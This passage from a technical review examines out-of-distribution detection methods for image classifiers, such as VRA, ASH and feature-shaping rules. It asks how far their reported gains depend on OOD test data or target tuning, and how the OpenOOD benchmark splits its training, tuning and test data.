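Part of this shape can be derived without any OOD data. Because the correction in g* averages zero over ID data, a function that lowers both ends must raise the middle. Xu and Lian (2023) use a similar argument to justify γ in *VRA*, an earlier preprint of the same work. But concluding that both ends should be lowered requires data or an assumption. In the preprint, Xu and Lian reach this conclusion by treating ID and OOD activations as normally distributed, with a mean of 0.6 for ID data and 0.2 or 0.3 for OOD data, but they don't explain where these numbers come from. In the conference paper, the histograms provide the motivation instead.

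The three OOD datasets in those histograms are also test sets in the main ImageNet comparison, where the only other test set is Textures. The table gives FPR95 for the ResNet-50.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.40 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| VRA | 15.70 | 26.94 | 37.85 | 21.47 | 25.49 |
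| VRA+ | 15.48 | 23.50 | 34.62 | 19.66 | 23.31 |

VRA's whole net gain over ReAct comes from Textures, which was not in the histograms. Averaged over the three datasets that were (iNaturalist, SUN and Places), VRA is slightly worse than ReAct, at 26.8% against 26.1%. If the function's shape had closely fitted those three datasets, VRA should have gained most on them. Lowering small activations therefore seems to help beyond the datasets that suggested it. But Textures is only one dataset, and a standard one in this field, so it is not much of a test on unseen data.

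Test results can also influence the shape when researchers try several and keep the best. Xu and colleagues compare VRA with VRA+, VRA++, a step function, and a version that multiplies the middle piece by a constant. VRA++ combines a quadratic function of the activations with the energy score. On the CIFAR-10 test sets, average FPR95 ranges from 15.5% for VRA++ to 35.8% for the worst setting of the step function. A choice among so few shapes carries little information compared with a histogram, but a difference of a few points of FPR95 is enough to change a ranking.

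VRA's shape also depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues tested it on eight ImageNet classifiers. Its average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 88.6% on a ResNet-50, but between 16.7% and 35.7% on four transformers and two networks built from multi-layer perceptrons, far below the 50% expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues argue that feature-shaping methods rely on rules "manually designed for specific OOD datasets and model architectures".

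Xu and colleagues treated transformers separately because many activations in these networks are negative. They plotted new histograms of ID and OOD data and found that, for transformers, g* amplifies activations close to zero and reduces those far from zero. A rule with this shape raised average AUROC for one vision transformer from 74.3% with the energy score to 85.8%. ID data alone would have shown that many activations are negative and that the original rule was therefore a poor fit, but the replacement rule came from the OOD histograms.

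Xu and colleagues say they tuned VRA's constants, the two percentiles and γ, on Gaussian noise, following Sun and colleagues. Their preprint reports the same VRA results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but doesn't describe a tuning set, so only their later account supports the claim that the constants came from noise. If that account is right, VRA had access to OOD data through the shape of its activation function but was not target tuned.

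### Histograms from 1% and from all of the data

Xu and colleagues then tested how much better a closer approximation to g* could perform. For VRA-True, they assumed that all ID and OOD data are available in advance, made histograms from them, and used the formula for g* directly. For VRA-Fake-True, they made the histograms from a random 1% of the ID and OOD data. In the ImageNet tests, the OOD sample is about 100 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and 56 from Textures. The table gives averages over the OOD test sets, six for each CIFAR dataset and four for ImageNet.

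| ID data | Measure | Energy | VRA | VRA-Fake-True | VRA-True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 26.55 | 17.74 | 13.27 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 94.57 | 96.47 | 97.75 | 99.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 68.45 | 47.12 | 23.62 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 81.19 | 90.21 | 94.20 | 99.69 |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 58.41 | 25.49 | 13.09 | 3.50 |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 86.17 | 94.57 | 96.89 | 99.31 |

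(The VRA figures for CIFAR-100 match Xu and colleagues' results for VRA combined with ODIN's score. With the energy score, they report an FPR95 of 53.24% and an AUROC of 88.74%. If the two histogram versions use the energy score, the table understates their advantage on CIFAR-100 by about six points of FPR95.)

Xu and colleagues write that both versions achieve "near-perfect results", and their conclusion repeats this for a detector that knows only a small fraction of the OOD samples. This is true of VRA-True but not of VRA-Fake-True, which, with 1% of the OOD data, still accepts 13% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and almost 24% on CIFAR-100. VRA++, which has a better ID-side design and uses no OOD histogram when it runs, has FPR95s of 15.5%, 35.2% and 18.6% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Compared with VRA++, using the 1% sample lowers FPR95 by only about two points on CIFAR-10,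 but by almost twelve on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues disclose that both versions use OOD data. They call them ideal cases, present them as an analysis of the upper limit on performance, and leave them out of the tables that compare VRA with other detectors, so no published ranking depends on them. In the preprint, but not in the conference paper, they also warn that the experiment "may not be so reliable" because it uses the OOD data on which the detector is evaluated.

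"Upper bound" is a loose description of VRA-True. The function g* is optimal for the gap between average activations, not for AUROC or FPR95, so another function of the same histograms might do better. More importantly, Xu and colleagues' plots show a separate g* for each OOD dataset. If VRA-True works the same way, its results come from a detector that changes its activation function for each test set. A deployed detector uses one function for all inputs, and no single function can match several different optima. Finding better approximations to g*, as Xu and colleagues propose, may therefore close only part of the gap between VRA and VRA-True.

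### How much memorisation could add

VRA-True computes its histograms from the same images it later scores, so its results can reflect chance features of those images as well as real differences between ID and OOD data. An idealised calculation for the correction term alone shows how large the effect of chance can be.

Suppose that ID and OOD images come from the same distribution, so the true AUROC of any detector is 0.5. Each group has n images, and each image has m independent features. For every feature, a designer makes one histogram from the ID images and one from the OOD images, both with the same B equally likely bins. The score of an image is the sum of 1 − p_out/p_in over its features, with both densities taken from the histograms.

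With n = 1000 and B = 20, each bin should hold about 50 images from each group, but the actual counts vary. Suppose one bin has 57 ID images and 44 OOD images. The correction for this bin is 1 − 44/57 = 0.23, and it applies to every image in the bin. More ID images than OOD images benefit, because the correction is positive only when the bin has more ID images. In bins with more OOD images, the correction is negative and applies to more OOD images than ID images.

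For one feature, the average correction is zero over the ID images and about −2(B − 1)/n over the OOD images. The variance within each group is also about 2(B − 1)/n. Summing over m independent features multiplies these averages and variances by m. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score then has mean 2m(B − 1)/n and twice that variance. If it is roughly normal, then

AUROC ≈ Φ(√(m(B − 1)/n))

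where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For m = 100, B = 20 and n = 1000, this is Φ(1.38), or about 0.92. FPR95 would be about 38%, when its true value is 95%. On new images from the same distribution, the AUROC of this detector would drop back to 0.5.

VRA-True could memorise this much only if it has a separate histogram for each feature. If all features share one histogram, chance surpluses mostly average out and the number of features drops out of the formula, leaving Φ(√((B − 1)/n)), which is 0.55 in the example. The difference is larger at the scale of the ImageNet experiment, for which Xu and Lian used 100 bins in the preprint and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. With 10,000 images in each group, separate histograms would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1 by memorisation alone, and a shared histogram would give 0.54. Real features are correlated,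 which reduces the effect, but even 200 independent features with separate histograms would give 0.92.

Xu and colleagues never say whether they used one histogram for all features or a separate one for each. Their plots show a single curve for each dataset, which suggests a shared histogram. But they also stress that distributions differ between features, and say this is why they set VRA's thresholds by percentile. A public implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vra*, computes these thresholds separately for each feature from ID training data.

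The results also point towards separate histograms. In the ImageNet tests, 100 OOD images contain about 200,000 activations, which should be plenty for one shared histogram with 100 bins. With a shared histogram, VRA-Fake-True should therefore do almost as well as VRA-True, but its FPR95 is between 10 and 22 points higher. In the preprint's results for CIFAR-10 against Places365, a set of scene photographs, VRA-True has an FPR95 of 0.00%, compared with 39.4% for the energy score and 40.0% for VRA. Separate histograms could achieve this through memorisation, but it is hard to see how one curve applied to every feature could. The case isn't conclusive, because 100 images would leave separate 100-bin histograms very sparse, and Xu and colleagues may have used fewer bins for the 1% version.

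### What the 1% version rules out

VRA-Fake-True gives much better evidence that OOD statistics are useful. If Xu and colleagues scored it on the whole of each dataset, as their description suggests, about 99% of the images were not used to build its histograms. AUROC is computed from pairs of ID and OOD images, and only 2% of the pairs include an image used in the histograms. Even if the detector ranked all of that 2% correctly, its AUROC on the new images alone would be at most about 0.1 points below the reported figure. Memorising individual images therefore can't explain its lead of 1.3 to 4.0 AUROC points over VRA.

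The difference between VRA-Fake-True and VRA-True is harder to interpret. VRA-True has more accurate histograms, but it can also memorise the data it is scored on, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Computing the histograms from half of each dataset and scoring the other half would separate them.

Neither version shows whether the gain would hold for OOD images from another source, since a random 1% of a dataset comes from the same source as the other 99%. Xu and colleagues did not compute g* from one OOD dataset and test it on another. The three functions they plotted have a common shape, so some of the gain would probably remain, but VRA already captures much of that shape.

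There is indirect evidence that the histograms do more than help detect unfamiliar classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD datasets for ImageNet, and found an ImageNet class in 59.5% of those from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. Places has a hayfield category, for example, and hay is an ImageNet class. A detector that responded only to whether an image shows a familiar class would accept about 95% of the images that contain an ImageNet class. Even if SUN, which was not in their survey, had no such images, the detector's average FPR95 over the four test sets would be about 21%.

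VRA-Fake-True has an average FPR95 of 13.1%, and VRA-True has 3.5%. With an average that low, VRA-True's FPR95 on Places can't be above 14%, so it rejects at least three quarters of the Places images that show an ImageNet class. Ordinary detectors also wrongly reject such images. VRA's FPR95 on Places is 37.9%, well below the roughly 57% that a perfect detector of unfamiliar classes would have, perhaps because the ResNet-50 fails to detect many objects in the background. But below about 57%, a lower FPR95 on Places has to come from rejecting more images of familiar classes.

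## Optimal feature shaping with and without the OOD term

VRA-True and VRA differ in the form of their activation functions as well as in access to OOD data, so the OOD data may not account for the whole gap between them. Zhao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by deriving one shaping rule in two versions, with and without a term for OOD data, and testing both on the same ResNet-50 and eight OOD datasets.

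### A multiplier for each range of activation values

The rule starts from the largest logit. Apart from a constant, this logit is the sum of w_i z_i over all features, where z_i is the value of feature i and w_i is the weight that connects it to the winning class. Zhao and colleagues group these products by the value of the feature. They take the range between the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of the training features, cut it into K = 100 intervals of equal width, and compute what each interval contributes to the logit:

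I_k(x) = Σ w_i z_i, summed over the features whose value lies in interval k

A shaping rule multiplies every feature in interval k by the same number θ_k. If the winning class stays the same, the shaped logit is Σ_k θ_k I_k(x). (Shaping changed the winning class for 6.8% of training images on the ResNet-50.)

Let a be the vector of average contributions over ID images, and b the same for OOD images. Zhao and colleagues look for the multipliers that put the two average logits as far apart as possible:

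maximise Σ_k θ_k (a_k − b_k), subject to Σ_k θ_k² = K

Without the constraint, doubling every multiplier would double the gap and leave the ranking unchanged. The solution points in the direction of a − b:

θ = √K (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Removing b leaves a formula that needs only ID data:

θ = √K a / ‖a‖

In this version, each interval's multiplier is proportional to the interval's average contribution on ID images. If that average is negative, so is the multiplier, and the rule flips the sign of the features in that interval. On the ResNet-50, activations below 0.5 often have negative weights.

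### The argument for dropping the term

Zhao and colleagues defend the shorter formula by considering two kinds of OOD data. Hard OOD images resemble ID images, so b should point in nearly the same direction as a. Easy OOD images produce lower logits, so b should be short. In both cases the part of b perpendicular to a is small, so they propose to ignore it.

The two formulas agree exactly when b = c·a for some c below 1, so dropping the term amounts to assuming that OOD images produce the same pattern of contributions as ID images, only weaker.

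The argument also has a gap. The right-angled part of b has to be small compared with what is left of a after subtracting b, and for hard OOD data very little may be left. If r is the ratio ‖b‖/‖a‖ and φ is the angle between a and b, the angle between a − b and a has the tangent

r sin φ / (1 − r cos φ)

As b approaches a in length and direction, the numerator and denominator of this fraction shrink towards zero, and the angle can take almost any value. So the approximation is least reliable for hard OOD data, one of the two cases it was supposed to cover.

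### The paired comparison

The angles in the table come from r and cos φ, which Zhao and colleagues measured on each OOD dataset. For the version with the OOD term, they fitted the multipliers to each OOD dataset and tested them on the same dataset, which makes this version an oracle detector. Species contains photographs of organisms, and OpenImage-O contains varied web photographs.

| OOD data | ‖b‖/‖a‖ | cos φ | Angle between a − b and a | AUROC with OOD term | AUROC without |
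|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 19° | 78.69 | 78.59 |
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 12° | 96.53 | 96.63 |
| SUN | 0.55 | 0.98 | 13° | 92.90 | 92.84 |
| Places | 0.59 | 0.99 | 11° | 90.06 | 90.15 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.56 | 0.98 | 14° | 92.31 | 92.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | 52° | 70.19 | 59.33 |
| Textures | 0.51 | 0.96 | 16° | 95.82 | 95.48 |
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 19° | 99.32 | 99.34 |

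On seven datasets, OOD access changed AUROC by at most 0.34 points, lowering it slightly on four of them. On ImageNet-O, it raised AUROC by 10.9 points. Access can lower AUROC because the rule maximises the gap between average logits rather than AUROC itself.

The angles explain most of this pattern. The cosine of the angle is the share of the largest possible gap that the ID-only multipliers achieve. That share is between 94% and 98% on the seven datasets and about 61% on ImageNet-O. Because the published figures are rounded, the ImageNet-O angle could be from about 42° to 58°. The part of b perpendicular to a is about the same size on ImageNet-O as on iNaturalist, at 0.13 and 0.12 times the length of a. But subtracting b leaves 0.53 of a's length in a's direction on iNaturalist and only 0.10 on ImageNet-O.

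ImageNet-O is a special case because it contains only pictures of things outside the ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. Another ResNet-50 would be expected to label them confidently too, and the softmax baseline has an AUROC of only 28.6%. On a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the ID-only rule reached 71.8% on ImageNet-O.

The 10.9-point difference also depended on fitting the multipliers to ImageNet-O itself. When Zhao and colleagues fitted them to iNaturalist instead, AUROC on ImageNet-O was 60.0%, only 0.7 points above the ID-only version. Average AUROC over all eight datasets was 88.13% with the iNaturalist fit, 88.20% with a fit to images of Gaussian noise and 88.11% with the ID-only version.

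The choice of OOD data mattered more on MLP-Mixer-B, a network built from multi-layer perceptrons. Fitting to iNaturalist raised AUROC on that dataset from 82.4% to 84.8%, and on SUN and Places by about two points. But it lowered AUROC on MNIST from 95.2% to 86.7%, and the average over the eight datasets fell slightly.

### Why the histogram oracles gained more

On iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, both versions of Zhao and colleagues' rule have an average AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 96.9% for VRA-Fake-True and 99.3% for VRA-True.

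One likely reason is the number of parameters, though neither paper tests this. Zhao and colleagues' rule has 100 multipliers, shared across all 2,048 features, and ten intervals or fewer gave most of its improvement over the energy score. Even a single interval, which does little more than discard the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end, gave a large improvement. If VRA-True uses a separate histogram for each feature, it has about 200,000 numbers to set. It could then learn that one feature responds to leaves and another to brickwork, which a shared curve can't do, but it could also memorise far more.

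The objective may also matter. If the contributions I_k are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ for ID and OOD images, the best multipliers are proportional to Σ⁻¹(a − b), which gives less weight to intervals whose contributions vary a lot from image to image. Zhao and colleagues' constraint ignores this variation. They suggest that a different objective, such as log loss, might beat the ID-only rule when OOD data are available. The near-zero differences in the table therefore show that this particular rule gains little from OOD data, but a more flexible rule might gain much more from the same images.

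The ID-only version isn't entirely free of OOD influence either, since Zhao and colleagues support dropping b with measurements on the test sets. They don't appear to have tuned its constants on those sets. They kept the original range limits even though cutting the range at the 1st and 99th percentiles would have raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 88.5%.

### ASH and the change of architecture

ASH (activation shaping) is the most striking example of the hand-designed rules that Zhao and colleagues criticise. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed three versions. All of them set the lowest p per cent of an image's activations to zero. ASH-P stops there, ASH-B replaces the remaining activations with a single positive constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by

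exp(s₁/s₂)

where s₁ is the sum of all the activations and s₂ is the sum of those that remain. If the remaining activations hold half of the total, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If they hold 80%, it is about 3.5. ASH-S therefore amplifies images whose activity is spread over many features.

ASH computes both the cut-off and the factor from the image being scored, so it uses no statistics from any dataset, ID or OOD. OOD data can still influence the choice of p. Djurisic and colleagues call p = 90 the best-performing setting of ASH-S on ImageNet, and if they judged this on the test sets, p is target tuned. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes ASH as relying heavily on auxiliary OOD data.

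With ResNet-50, ASH-S averaged 95.1% AUROC on the four usual ImageNet test sets, and ReAct averaged 93.0%. Zhao and colleagues then ran ASH-S, with the original constants, on the same eight networks as VRA. The table gives average AUROC over their eight OOD datasets.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | ID-only shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 81.01 | 86.54 | 90.25 | 88.11 |
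| MobileNetV2 (convolutional) | 82.83 | 85.37 | 88.24 | 86.36 |
| ViT-B-16 (transformer) | 67.65 | 76.86 | 18.52 | 82.59 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 70.11 | 81.07 | 18.61 | 83.23 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 75.95 | 85.10 | 18.26 | 84.53 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 60.14 | 80.10 | 19.27 | 83.71 |
| MLP-Mixer-B (perceptrons) | 78.42 | 77.18 | 33.91 | 78.46 |
| MLP-Mixer-L (perceptrons) | 79.01 | 78.32 | 19.29 | 78.85 |

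An AUROC of 18.5% is much worse than guessing, but the scores still carry information, since reversing the ranking would give 81.5%, close to the ID-only rule's 82.6%. A designer with a few OOD images for ViT-B-16 would notice the problem at once, and flipping the sign would raise the AUROC by 63 points.

Pruning seems to be the main cause. On ViT-B-16, ASH-P, which only prunes, has 21.2% and VRA, which also prunes, has 35.7%, while ReAct, which doesn't prune, has 76.9%. In a ResNet-50, activations are never negative, so the lowest ones are close to zero and removing them changes little. In a transformer, pruning the lowest 60% or 90% of activations deletes large negative values along with small ones.

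The scaling step can also fail. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses ASH-S assuming that activations follow a normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero. If the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID data, then for a suitable p the scaling factor is larger on ID images, so scaling helps and pruning hurts. If the ratio is lower for ID data, scaling hurts and pruning helps. With negative activations, s₁ can be near zero or negative, and the factor no longer measures how widely the activity is spread.

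These failures could mean that designers fitted ASH to familiar OOD datasets, or only that they fitted it to one kind of network. Zhao and colleagues blame both, but their results mostly support the second explanation. They use four datasets (Species, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and MNIST) that Djurisic and colleagues did not use in their ImageNet tests. On these four, with ResNet-50, ASH-S averages 85.4%, compared with 82.5% for the ID-only rule and 75.0% for the energy score. It beats the energy score by more on these datasets (10.4 points) than on the familiar ones (8.1 points). With ViT-B-16, it fails on the familiar datasets too, with an AUROC of 6.7% on iNaturalist.

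However, a rule like ASH needs a certain pattern of activations, which depends on the network's training as well as its architecture. On a ViT-B-16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ASH-S reached a respectable 91.1%, though the energy score reached 97.2%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) finds that ASH-S has almost no effect on average with two convolutional networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18.

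The comparison is also uneven because Zhao and colleagues' ID-only rule recalculates its 100 multipliers from ID data for every network, while ASH-S keeps a p chosen for convolutional networks. Anyone installing a detector has the ID data, so the ID-only rule's advantage is legitimate, but a retuned ASH-S might do less badly. On CIFAR-10, the ID-only rule does worse than the energy score, averaging 88.3% over three networks against 91.2%.

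### Assumed and measured densities

The VRA formula needs the density of the OOD data, which Zhao and colleagues try to do without. *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi, 2025) also uses an OOD density, but assumes it. The paper specifies an ID density and an OOD density for an activation z and works out which shaping function suits the pair.

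Their shaped activation z̃ is random, with a normal distribution whose mean μ(z) and standard deviation both depend on z. In practice they use only μ(z) as the shaping function. They choose the distribution of z̃ to minimise

L = −[D(p_in ‖ p_out) + D(p_out ‖ p_in)] + α[I(z; z̃) − β I(z̃; y)]

Here p_in and p_out are the densities of z̃ under ID and OOD data, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and y indicates whether the input is ID or OOD. I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable provides about another. The first bracket rewards separation. The second, the information bottleneck, penalises any information z̃ keeps about z that doesn't help tell ID from OOD. Without this penalty, stretching μ(z) further would always increase the separation.

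The equation has no closed-form solution, so Mondal and colleagues minimise L by gradient descent. They always assume a normal ID density and try three OOD densities:

- With a normal OOD density, μ(z) rises and then falls, much like Zhao and colleagues' function. A larger α flattens the fall into a plateau, like ReAct's clipping.
- With a Laplace density, which has heavier tails, μ(z) is zero for small activations, as in VRA and ASH.
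- With a variant of the inverse Gaussian density, built to put OOD data where ID data are rare, the result resembles the Laplace case.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that ReAct implicitly assumes normally distributed OOD data and that VRA and ASH assume heavier tails. The resemblance between these methods' shaping functions and the theoretical ones offers some support, but two of the three densities they consider lead to nearly the same shape, so the shape doesn't identify the assumed density. ASH also processes all of an image's activations together, which their theory doesn't cover.

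A detector built from an assumed OOD density needs no OOD samples, so it can be ID-only, but the assumption may be wrong. In their illustrative example with normal distributions, Mondal and colleagues give OOD activations a higher mean than ID activations (0.5 against −0.5), while Xu, Chen and colleagues assume that normalised ID activations are higher. A measured density is right for the dataset it comes from, but measuring it requires access to OOD data.

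Researchers often check their assumptions against the test data. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested whether activations are normally distributed on five OOD datasets, all of which they also use to evaluate their detector. The average p-values were above 0.05, which they take as support, although failing to reject normality doesn't establish it. Mondal and colleagues plotted activations for their ImageNet test sets. The assumed densities roughly matched the plots for ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, but not for MobileNetV2 or ViT-L-16. Such a check is harmless if the assumption came first and stays the same whatever the outcome. If a designer picks the Laplace density because the plots look Laplacian, the density is in effect a rough estimate from the test data.

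The detector that Mondal and colleagues recommend depends even less on the assumed densities. It uses a shaping function from a piecewise-linear family (PLF), with three straight segments and seven parameters, that is broad enough to approximate all three of the derived shapes. The family comes from the theory, but a search selects the parameter values that best separate ID from OOD images in a validation set.

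The OOD validation images were Gaussian noise for ImageNet and a random subset of iSUN for CIFAR. iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, is also one of the eight test sets, so PLF is target tuned on that one. In a 2026 revision, Mondal and colleagues also tuned PLF on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and reported the highest average AUROC of any post-hoc detector in their ImageNet-1K comparison, 89.0% against 88.7% for ASH. OpenImage-O is one of the five test sets in that average.

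On four ImageNet classifiers, the noise-tuned PLF had an FPR95 between 1.8 and 5.5 points lower than Zhao and colleagues' ID-only rule. Its AUROC was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on three of the classifiers and 1.6 points lower on ViT-B-16. These differences reflect both the tuning on noise and the different family of functions, and separating the two effects would require a PLF tuned on ID data alone.

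## The OpenOOD benchmark and its separate data for training, tuning and testing

Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF on 1,763 OpenImage-O images, which match the tuning set that OpenOOD provides for ImageNet classifiers. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for training, tuning and testing, so researchers don't have to tune a detector on the images used to test it. This separation prevents the most direct leaks of test data. However, some tuning and test images come from the same source, and the results tables show only part of each method's access to OOD data.

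### How OpenOOD divides its data

Zhang and colleagues built version 1.5 around four ID datasets, each with its own OOD images.

| ID data | OOD images for training | OOD images for tuning | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 TinyImageNet classes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 TinyImageNet classes | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
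| ImageNet-200 | the other 800 ImageNet classes | part of OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | none | part of OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein selected by hand.

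The central rule is that no category in the OOD test images may appear in the OOD images used for training or tuning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 20 whole categories of TinyImageNet, 1,000 images in all, for tuning and used the rest for testing. For training outliers, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that TinyImageNet doesn't use and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because images that don't overlap with the test data are hard to find.

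Tuning also needs ID images, so the benchmark reserves 1,000 from CIFAR's test set and 5,000 from ImageNet's validation set. If a post-hoc detector has constants, the software tries a list of settings, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images, and uses it for every test set. ODIN therefore uses one temperature and one pixel shift for all six OOD datasets in a CIFAR benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also use the tuning images to pick the best saved version of a network during training, so even a method with no constants may receive a little OOD information.

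For CIFAR, OOD datasets are grouped by what their images show. Near-OOD images show objects, as CIFAR's do, and far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet has too many varied classes for this, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. A near-OOD dataset for ImageNet is therefore roughly one that was hard for the detectors of 2023, and a detector with different weaknesses might do worse on another dataset.

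Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A detector can't separate such a pair using differences in how the images were collected or resized, so these pairs are the most informative tests of whether it can recognise new classes.

OpenOOD leaves Places and Species out of its ImageNet tests, which also avoids the familiar objects that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in Places. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on whole datasets and on the few hundred images from each that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had verified as OOD. Using only the verified images raised the softmax baseline's AUROC from 80.6% to 86.0% on Places and from 75.2% to 84.4% on Species, but by less than half a point on iNaturalist and Textures.

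### The leakage charge and the error in version 1

Zhang and colleagues write that information about test OOD data leaks into detectors, and call the problem "pervasive" in the field. They surveyed more than 100 papers, but their published summary lists only the datasets each paper used, not how the detectors were tuned. Their evidence for the claim is a few named examples, including ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and OpenGAN. OpenGAN trains a generative adversarial network on a classifier's features and uses the network's discriminator as the detector.

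They list *Generalized ODIN* among works that set constants using test samples, but it fits poorly there because Hsu and colleagues chose its pixel shift using only in-distribution data.

Detectors that had looked strong with target tuning do badly under OpenOOD's rules. On CIFAR-10, ODIN averages 82.9% AUROC on near-OOD data and 88.0% on far-OOD data, below the softmax baseline's 88.0% and 90.7%. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector averages 60.4% and 73.9% on CIFAR-10, and its near-OOD average on CIFAR-100 is 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. OpenGAN averages 53.7% and 54.6% on CIFAR-10. The test sets and networks also differ from those in the original papers, so the loss of target tuning can't be the only cause of the weaker results.

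The first version of OpenOOD broke the category rule. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained some methods on outliers from the entire TinyImageNet training set, but also used TinyImageNet as a near-OOD test set for CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

However, the published results suggest that the problem had not become trivial. Outlier exposure, one of the methods trained on these images, had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the softmax baseline. The likely reason is that the training outliers also overlapped with the ID data. Yang and colleagues had removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images from the CIFAR-10 test and 2,502 from the CIFAR-100 test because these images showed CIFAR classes, but they describe the training outliers as "not purely OOD". The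 method was therefore being trained to give low-confidence predictions for some of the classes it was supposed to recognise. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier.

With the 597 cleaned classes of version 1.5, outlier exposure's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 94.8%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovered to 76.8%. A method can therefore score badly even with improper access to the test categories, so detecting leakage requires checking the data.

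### Tuning and test images from the same source

TinyImageNet supplies both tuning and test images for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O does the same for ImageNet. Because the tuning and test categories are disjoint, a detector can't learn from the tuning images what the test objects look like, but it could still learn how the dataset's images were selected, cropped or compressed.

The separation is also less clear for OpenImage-O than for TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues state the category rule for all tuning data, but they say only that 1,763 OpenImage-O images were "picked out". *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood* reads the two parts from separate lists of files, with 15,869 images for testing and 1,763 for tuning. The tuning part is a tenth of the total, which is consistent with a random split of the images. If the split was random, the same kinds of object probably appear in both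 parts.

Features of the source dataset are of some concern because detectors respond to more than new classes. Zhang and colleagues also tested full-spectrum detection, which adds unusual images of ImageNet classes, such as blurred photographs and artistic renditions, to the ID data. A good detector should accept these images, but near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods on ImageNet-1K, and the softmax baseline dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. If a change of style alone can make an image look unfamiliar to a detector, tuning on one dataset might strengthen the detector's response to that dataset's style.

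The effect on OpenOOD's averages is limited. TinyImageNet is one of two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR, so a four-point gain on it alone would raise the near-OOD average by two points. OpenImage-O is one of three far-OOD test sets for ImageNet, so the same gain there would raise the far-OOD average by 1.3 points.

A detector can benefit from the shared source only if it has constants to tune. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of how a classifier's training affects OOD detection, ran 21 detectors in OpenOOD's software and published the settings searched. Thirteen had no constants to search. The search covered seven percentiles for ASH and six for ReAct. GEN had the most settings, with 42 combinations of two constants.

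Choosing one of 42 settings conveys less than six bits of information about the tuning data, far less than VRA-True's histograms could hold. Lee and Kang found that tuning one constant on a validation set doesn't inflate a detector's AUROC. The choice of setting still matters, as ReAct's sensitivity to its percentile showed, but tuning on a few OOD images can prevent a bad choice without revealing much about the test set.

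The list of settings to search can also put a detector at a disadvantage. With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is identical to the softmax baseline, so a search that included this setting could always select the baseline. The search in *One Model, Many Behaviors* allowed only ε = 0.0014 and ε = 0.0028. If Zhang and colleagues used the same list, that would help explain why a tuned ODIN scored below the softmax baseline.

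More flexible detectors could gain more from tuning images that share a source with a test set. An extra 1.5 points on OpenImage-O alone would account for PLF's whole lead over ASH in Mondal and colleagues' average over five ImageNet test sets. Their figure for ASH equals the average of OpenOOD's own results, so ASH was probably tuned on the same images as PLF. But PLF has seven parameters, which gave it more ways to use those images. Leaving OpenImage-O out of the average would give a fairer estimate of PLF's lead on unseen data.

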